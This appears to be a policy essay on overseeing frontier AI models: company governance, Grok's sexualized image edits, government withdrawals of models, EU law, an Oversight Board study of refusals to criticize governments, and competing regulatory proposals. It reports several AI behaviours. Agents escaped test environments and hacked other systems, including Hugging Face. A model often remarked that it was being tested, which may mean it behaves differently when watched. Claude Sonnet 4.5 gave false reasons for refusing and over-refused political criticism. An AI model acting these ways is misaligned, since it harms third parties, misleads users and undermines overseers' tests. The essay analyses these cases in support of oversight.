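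Anthropic disclosed more information when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special "Class F" share, and that together with employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust will take control once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

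That seems a fair description of the Trust's powers. Directors can replace a chief executive or refuse to approve a plan, and managers may behave more cautiously because they know this. But choosing directors is a much less direct form of control than deciding whether a particular model needs more training. There is no publicly documented case of the Trust or OpenAI's committee changing or delaying a model. Either body could have acted in private, so this doesn't prove that they have had no influence.

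### Grok's image generation

Governments have obtained faster and more visible results, though some of these results restricted who could use a model without changing what it would do. In late December 2025, many users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or with less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

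Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced a separate investigation on 14 January. X also changed what Grok could do. On 9 January, it limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, who could still edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok from making these edits for all users, including subscribers.

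To test the new restriction, nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and their colleagues, fully clothed, and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person pictured had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, that difference could easily be due to chance. Similar requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all failed.

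Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in large numbers. X had therefore changed Grok's most visible version much more than the private chatbot. The investigations, the two national blocks and the public outrage came within a few days of one another, so we can't separate their effects. But it is hard to believe that X would have restricted a popular feature twice in one week without that pressure.

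Reuters could tell, without seeing any code, that the product didn't match the announcement. The rival chatbots' refusals also show that an effective restriction was technically possible.

### Taking models out of use

The United States has gone further by removing models from use. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the arrangement as licensing in practice, although an executive order issued in June, before Anthropic's withdrawal, had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

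Withdrawing a model leaves its weights unchanged, unlike the deletion the FTC ordered at Rite Aid. When the two Anthropic models returned after 19 days, only a comparison of old and new answers could have shown whether they behaved differently. If the government had published its conditions for their return, outsiders would have known which differences to look for. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

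The American action was much more drastic than the European Commission's threat over TikTok Lite, but it came without a comparable public promise about future behavior.

### Europe's two laws

The European Union can now act under two laws. One is the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike UK AISI, the Commission does not have to rely on a voluntary agreement for access to models.

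These powers are too new to have a track record. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which may affect the outcome. If they are right, the Commission could have no power over the tests in which a model caused harm, despite having strong powers over the model once it is released.

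The other law is the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules. AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, including with the risk assessment the Act requires of large platforms.

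The AI Act and the Digital Services Act partly overlap. Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface told AFP that OpenAI already had to manage risks under the AI Act, but that the Digital Services Act could widen the scope. The Digital Services Act regulates the service people use, so a risk assessment could cover features around the model, such as notifications or age checks. But OpenAI will write the assessment itself, as TikTok and Meta do for their platforms. The designation did not require any particular change to ChatGPT's answers.

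### The Oversight Board tests other companies' models

Meta's Oversight Board has tried to influence frontier models, though it has no authority over most of them. Its earlier cases examined government pressure on Meta to remove posts. In March 2026, it tested whether chatbots' underlying models reflected similar restrictions, and published the results in July.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board selected five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, it chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government in general.

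The Board's staff wrote seven requests. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the target, and two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. The staff sent each request five times in English, from Australia, and received 13,524 usable responses out of a possible 14,000. They labeled the refusals with a classifier that agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390.

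The models refused 34% of requests to criticize authorities in the restrictive places but only 14% in the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences, as these figures for eight of the ten models show:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
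| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced critical flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts, but refused every time for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Its stated reason was sometimes that it did not make such material about any political leader, which was evidently false. The Board rightly warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

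After adjusting for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a confidence interval of about 2.8 to 27. The existence of a gap is therefore much more certain than its size, as one would expect with only ten places.

The cause is less clear. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwanese authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places, a gap that Taiwanese law can't explain. The models may have learned to be cautious about places that often appear in tense political discussions, or they may associate Taiwan with China. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor acknowledges that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by the companies rather than deliberate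 censorship.

Fortune (2026) later described the Board's results alongside a study in *Nature*, which found that Chinese state-controlled media had entered AI training data and could influence answers about China. This could explain some of the Board's results, but not the refusals to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. A company-wide policy doesn't explain the results well either, since Google's two models behaved so differently.

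The models also refused 41% of requests for an opinion in both groups of places, and over 90% of requests about violence. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often because of the danger to the user. That may be good advice for someone in Riyadh, but it makes less sense for an Australian planning a march in Brisbane. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, the two models that never refused to criticize a government, also refused the fewest requests about violence (72% and 73%). If a company simply trained its model to refuse less, the model might therefore criticize governments more readily but also comply with more requests about violence.

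The Board also tested the models through the interfaces that businesses use, with the cloud providers' optional filters off, so its results don't show exactly what users of the ChatGPT or Claude apps would have seen. Like other tests of outputs alone, these tests can't show what caused the refusals.

The Board asked AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests, tell users when a legal restriction affects an answer, and check for such effects throughout development. It made these requests in a research report, not a case or policy opinion, so none of the companies, including Meta, had to reply.

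Several AI companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press' questions about the study, according to its article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). No company appears to have since announced a change in response to the study. A company could still have adjusted a model without announcing it, and newer models might behave differently for other reasons. The Board published its prompts, so anyone can send them to newer models and compare the refusal rates.

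## Proposals for overseeing frontier models

In 2026, AI companies, their employees, legislators and members of Meta's Oversight Board all proposed new ways to oversee frontier models. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters that appeared between July and October, including one from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. All four called for independent oversight, but relatively few people signed more than one.

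The main designs differ most in what the overseer could do about a dangerous model:

| | Independent board | Auditors under the White House accord | Industry-funded regulator | Main bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a model | Binding decisions within an agreed remit, plus recommendations | None announced | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Government could block a dangerous model |
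| Access | Left open | Left open in the announced deadlines | The model, up to 30 days before release | Evaluations; under one bill, government staff inside the company |
| Funding | Company money that the company can't take back | Presumably the company | The industry | Presumably the government |
| Who appoints it | The board chooses its own members | The company | Undecided | The government |
| Penalty | Public criticism | None, since the pledges are voluntary | Exclusion from the US market | A blocked release; under one bill, liability for harm |

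### An independent board

Yoshino and Lemos urge frontier companies to consider independent bodies that decide specific questions about whether the company lives up to its stated values and that publish their reasons. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could lose their seats only for cause. The bodies would apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, such as a published constitution or international human rights law.

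Other Board members have made similar arguments. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience at the Board to assess what AI oversight would need. Her earlier *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* described the document that guides Anthropic's Claude models as about "vibes, not rights". On 1 October the Board itself addressed AI companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the Board said that an oversight body needs a diverse membership, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

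All of them have an interest in presenting the Board as a model. But Yoshino was fairly open about its limits in the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). He said its recommendations had mattered more than its binding rulings, and that a board starting today should not depend on Meta alone for funding.

Yoshino also explained why no other social media company had joined. Rivals saw the Board as part of Meta, worried about confidentiality and didn't want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free. He concluded that if one AI company sets up a board, its competitors will probably stay out, so each company would need its own. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board suggests an industry-wide fund. That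 would make a board less dependent on a single company, but somebody would still have to make the companies pay.

The cross-check affair points to a weakness in this design. The Oversight Board already had protected funding, fixed terms and binding rulings when Facebook left out important facts about its special treatment of prominent users. Those protections made it harder for Facebook to punish the Board, but they didn't make the company more forthcoming. Yoshino and Lemos's list of minimum features doesn't include a right to see logs, internal test results or unreleased models, which an AI board would need in its charter.

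An oversight body for frontier models would need a different kind of binding decision from one that reviews social media posts, because a model has no equivalent of a single post that the company can restore. One possibility is the power to order a particular test and delay a release until the company publishes the result.

A company's own commitments are an unreliable standard if the company can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic largely removed a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place, according to Just Security. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He may be right, but a board enforcing the pledge would have suddenly lost its standard. The charter could require the company to give notice of such changes and answer the board's objections before making them.

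### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the approach self-regulatory. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

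Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the accord's first deadline is 31 December, by which each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

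The order of these steps is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit. The company also sets these standards itself, so it could pass its audit by making them undemanding.

Guidehouse's work on housing ads shows that an auditor paid by the company it audits needs numerical targets, a right to data and a judge to settle disputes. Meta paid Guidehouse, but the settlement provided all three. The same advertising system had much less effect on job and credit ads, for which Meta had no court-approved targets. The accord's published deadlines include none of the three provisions.

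Shortly before the accord, a network of organizations that test AI systems set out stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to let evaluators work inside them, with these conditions:

- AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings.
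- The evaluator must have full editorial control and disclose its methods, its findings and the kind of access it had.
- Each company should use several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.

The Forum's members would get work from such a system, but the conditions are sensible. The first condition would rule out an arrangement like Oracle's at TikTok, where the inspector is also a part owner and supplier.

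Political pressure could still make the accord more effective than its wording suggests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But neither companies nor the public can know what the warning means in practice.

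### An industry-funded regulator

The United States already has a private regulator for securities brokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers pay for it, and it can fine them or expel them from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

In July 2026, DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Google's version would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later be required to release a model in the United States.

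That condition would fill a gap in the testing of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic changed the model after Apollo's warning but launched it without results from Apollo on the final version. A regulator with control over the American market could have required a second test. But 30 days may be too short to include one. The UK AI Security Institute spent several months attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, with repairs after each round. A regulator could probably find a serious fault in 30 days but might not have time to check the repair, so it would need either earlier access or the power to extend the deadline.

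*How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a deeper problem with the tests. Elham Tabassi, who used to advise the US standards agency NIST on AI, said the regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". Once a model must pass a test to be sold, developers will train for the test. They can also run it privately and submit a model only when they expect it to pass. The public may think a model that passes is safe, although the regulator has checked for only a few dangers.

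FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a narrow majority on its board. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in the same discussion that this isn't enough, because public members can share the industry's interests. She would have one organization write the safety standards and another evaluate the models, and would keep the funding separate from both.

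### The bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
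- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

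The TikTok Lite case supports letting regulators stop a product quickly. The European Commission's threat of a suspension worked within two days, whereas its ordinary case against TikTok's addictive design took two years to reach even a preliminary finding. The MONITOR Act would go further, because a company would have to wait for the regulator's approval. This would give the company a strong reason to cooperate, but a slow or overcautious regulator could hold back useful models.

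The SAFE AI Act's liability rule applies even to failures that no regulator foresaw. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no part in the test. If OpenAI had to pay for such damage, it would have a financial reason to look for dangers that no official had thought of. Liability works less well for a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay for it.

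OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators would not need a license, and that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

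This is a very high bar. Grok's sexualized images of real people did serious harm, but a court would probably not have called them an imminent catastrophe. The draft also fits poorly with the public position of Anthropic's chief executive, who has proposed a regulator like the one for aviation. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it, whereas under the draft the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. Still, Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, because the government made it withdraw two models in June 2026 without publishing the conditions for their return.

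### Where the comparison with content moderation breaks down

Most of the evidence about oversight boards comes from content moderation, where the overseer judges what users may post. Carozza and Nossel (2025) point out in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that a dispute over a chatbot is about what the company's own product told the user. American law generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but legal experts largely agree that it won't protect chatbots' answers in the same way. Courts may therefore play a larger role in overseeing chatbots than they have in overseeing social media.

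A frontier model is also much harder to measure. A hate speech classifier does one task, so an overseer can describe its performance with precision and recall. A frontier model can explain a contract, write software and comfort a grieving user, and no single error rate covers all of these. The overseer has to decide which uses to test and may choose the wrong ones.

Repairing a frontier model is also riskier. When Meta removed the Colombian police cartoon from its matching bank, the change affected only copies of that image. Further training can also change a model's unrelated answers, and an overseer that reran only the failed tests would miss those changes.

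Frontier models also change quickly. A company may replace its model in less time than the Oversight Board allows itself to decide a case, so an order about one version could be obsolete by the time the company receives it.

Unlike a classifier, a frontier model might behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, so the overseer also needs records of that use.

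Finally, an appeal can restore a post, but it can't undo a cyberattack or make someone forget how to build a weapon. A developer also can't take back model weights that people have downloaded. A moderation board can therefore wait for a mistake and study it, but the overseer of a frontier model has to act on dangers like these before release, on evidence that the harm might happen.

The comparison holds much better for everyday complaints. Carozza and Nossel think users should be able to object to an answer they consider false or harmful, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. Correcting one answer would not change the model, just as 210 successful appeals did not remove the cartoon from Meta's bank. But an overseer could use many similar complaints to decide where to look. Chatbot companies also face familiar questions about satire, impersonation and disinformation, which they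 will have to answer in many languages and political systems.

The overseer also faces much the same practical demands. It still has to get facts from a company that may prefer not to share them, ask for something specific and check the result.

### An example: unsafe advice in long conversations

Suppose several people complain that a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. Every complaint concerns a very long conversation. An overseer with legal powers decides to investigate. (All the figures that follow are invented.)

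The overseer's staff write 200 scenarios with doctors' help. They put each one to the model twice, once at the start of a conversation and once after 60 friendly messages. Doctors judge the final answers without knowing how long each conversation was. They find 4 unsafe answers (2%) in the short conversations and 24 (12%) in the long ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Anyone with output-only access could do this much, but to find out how often real users receive such advice, the overseer needs the company's logs, which contain 10,000 long conversations a month about stopping a medicine. The overseer draws a random sample of 500 itself, so that the company can't leave out the worst ones. Its staff read them on the company's servers, with the names removed, and find 75 unsafe answers (15%), which implies about 1,500 a month. The rate is somewhat higher than in the tests,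 perhaps because the scenarios were too mild or the model recognized some as tests.

The overseer also asks for the system instructions, the dates of recent changes to the model and the company's own safety tests. It learns that the company had tested only short conversations and so had missed the problem.

The order that follows gives the company three days to make the chatbot show a warning to talk to a doctor or pharmacist whenever a long conversation turns to stopping a medicine. This is crude, but the company can do it without retraining the model. Within 60 days, the chatbot must give unsafe answers in no more than 3% of long test conversations and refuse no more than 6% of harmless questions about medicines. The company can choose how to meet these limits. Without the limit on refusals, it could meet the limit on unsafe answers by making the chatbot refuse to discuss medicine at all.

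The overseer now expands its test set to 600 scenarios. It gives 100 to the company's engineers, keeps the other 500 secret and adds 500 harmless questions.

| Version | Unsafe answers in 500 long conversations | Refusals of 500 harmless questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 (12%) | 25 (5%) | Order issued |
| First repair | 10 (2%) | 60 (12%) | Fails, too many refusals |
| Second repair | 12 (2.4%) | 28 (5.6%) | Passes |
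| New model, six months later | 35 (7%) | 20 (4%) | Fails, too many unsafe answers |

The second repair passes, but with 500 scenarios a measured rate of 2.4% is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The overseer should therefore say in advance that its limit applies to the measured rate, or use more scenarios. It also has to replace some scenarios after each round, because the company can see them when the tests run on its servers.

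A month after the second repair goes live, the overseer samples another 500 real conversations and finds 20 unsafe answers (4%), down from 15%. Part of that drop could come from a change in what users ask, but such a change can't explain the improvement in the tests, because users don't influence the test scenarios. The overseer also runs each replacement scenario on the original version to make sure the test hasn't become easier.

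Six months later, the company wants to replace the model. The order applies to the chatbot rather than to one version of it, so the new model has to meet the same limits. It fails, and the company has to keep the old model in service until it fixes the problem. Meta's Oversight Board lacks this protection when Meta replaces a classifier.

If the company misses a deadline, it pays a daily fine based on the chatbot's revenue. A fixed sum could be too small to matter, as the Dutch court's penalty may have been for Meta. Hiding a failure costs more than reporting one, because otherwise the company would be better off not looking for failures. The company can appeal to a court, but the temporary warning stays until the court decides.

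Probably none of the American proposals would carry this case through to the end. An independent board could investigate if its charter gave it access to the logs, but it could issue the order only if the company had agreed to that power beforehand. An auditor under the accord could report the problem. The industry-funded regulator would look for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, not bad medical advice. Anthropic's draft would apply only to catastrophes. The three main bills could help if their definition of a dangerous model is broad enough. Europe's Digital Services Act comes closer because it covers the service people use, including its risks to their health.

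### Objections to stronger oversight

A common objection is that outsiders don't know enough to judge frontier models. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, agreed in the discussion with Klonick and colleagues that talent is scarce, but he partly blamed the AI companies. He said they hire the competent auditors and then ask why there aren't any. A regulator would have to offer competitive pay or borrow specialists for particular tests. Some of the expertise can be nontechnical, since the medicine case needed doctors at least as much as engineers.

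Nguyen also expected hostile governments to try to steal the regulator's information. This is a serious objection to a single central body, which would hold details of the unrepaired weaknesses in every major model. To reduce the risk, the body could run its tests on the companies' own systems, never keep copies of the weights, and publish the details of a flaw only after it is repaired. Outside testing still adds some risk, as Anthropic found when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

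The founding Board member writing in Just Security thinks a body that only takes up cases after harm has occurred is structurally too slow for AI, and wants it to give guidance on new risks in advance. Temporary orders would also help. But holding back a safe model can also do harm, especially if it would have helped people find and fix security flaws before attackers used them.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, can happen in ways other than appointing friendly officials. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to the confidential process the US government now uses to test frontier models. If only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage. Publishing the rules would remove that disadvantage, but expensive tests could still favor large companies, so the requirements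 should depend on how dangerous a model is.

A private board could also help a company by making legislation seem unnecessary. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence that Meta's Board had slowed regulation, and the European Union passed the Digital Services Act after the Board began its work. This is weak evidence that the Board had no such effect, because nobody knows what legislators elsewhere would have done without it.

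The risk of state control over speech is the hardest objection to answer. A government that can block a model could demand changes to its political answers, and if the process is secret, the public might never find out. Models may already reflect some governments' restrictions without any such order. The Oversight Board called this "censorship by proxy" when it published its tests of ten models, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The law could let the regulator block a model only for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, require it to publish its orders, and let companies challenge them in court.

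Even the order about medicines carries some of this risk. Officials pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including satire, and a future government could label a chatbot's criticism of its health policy as unsafe advice. The overseer could reduce the risk by publishing the 100 scenarios it gave to the company, with the doctors' reasons for each judgement, so that other doctors could object.
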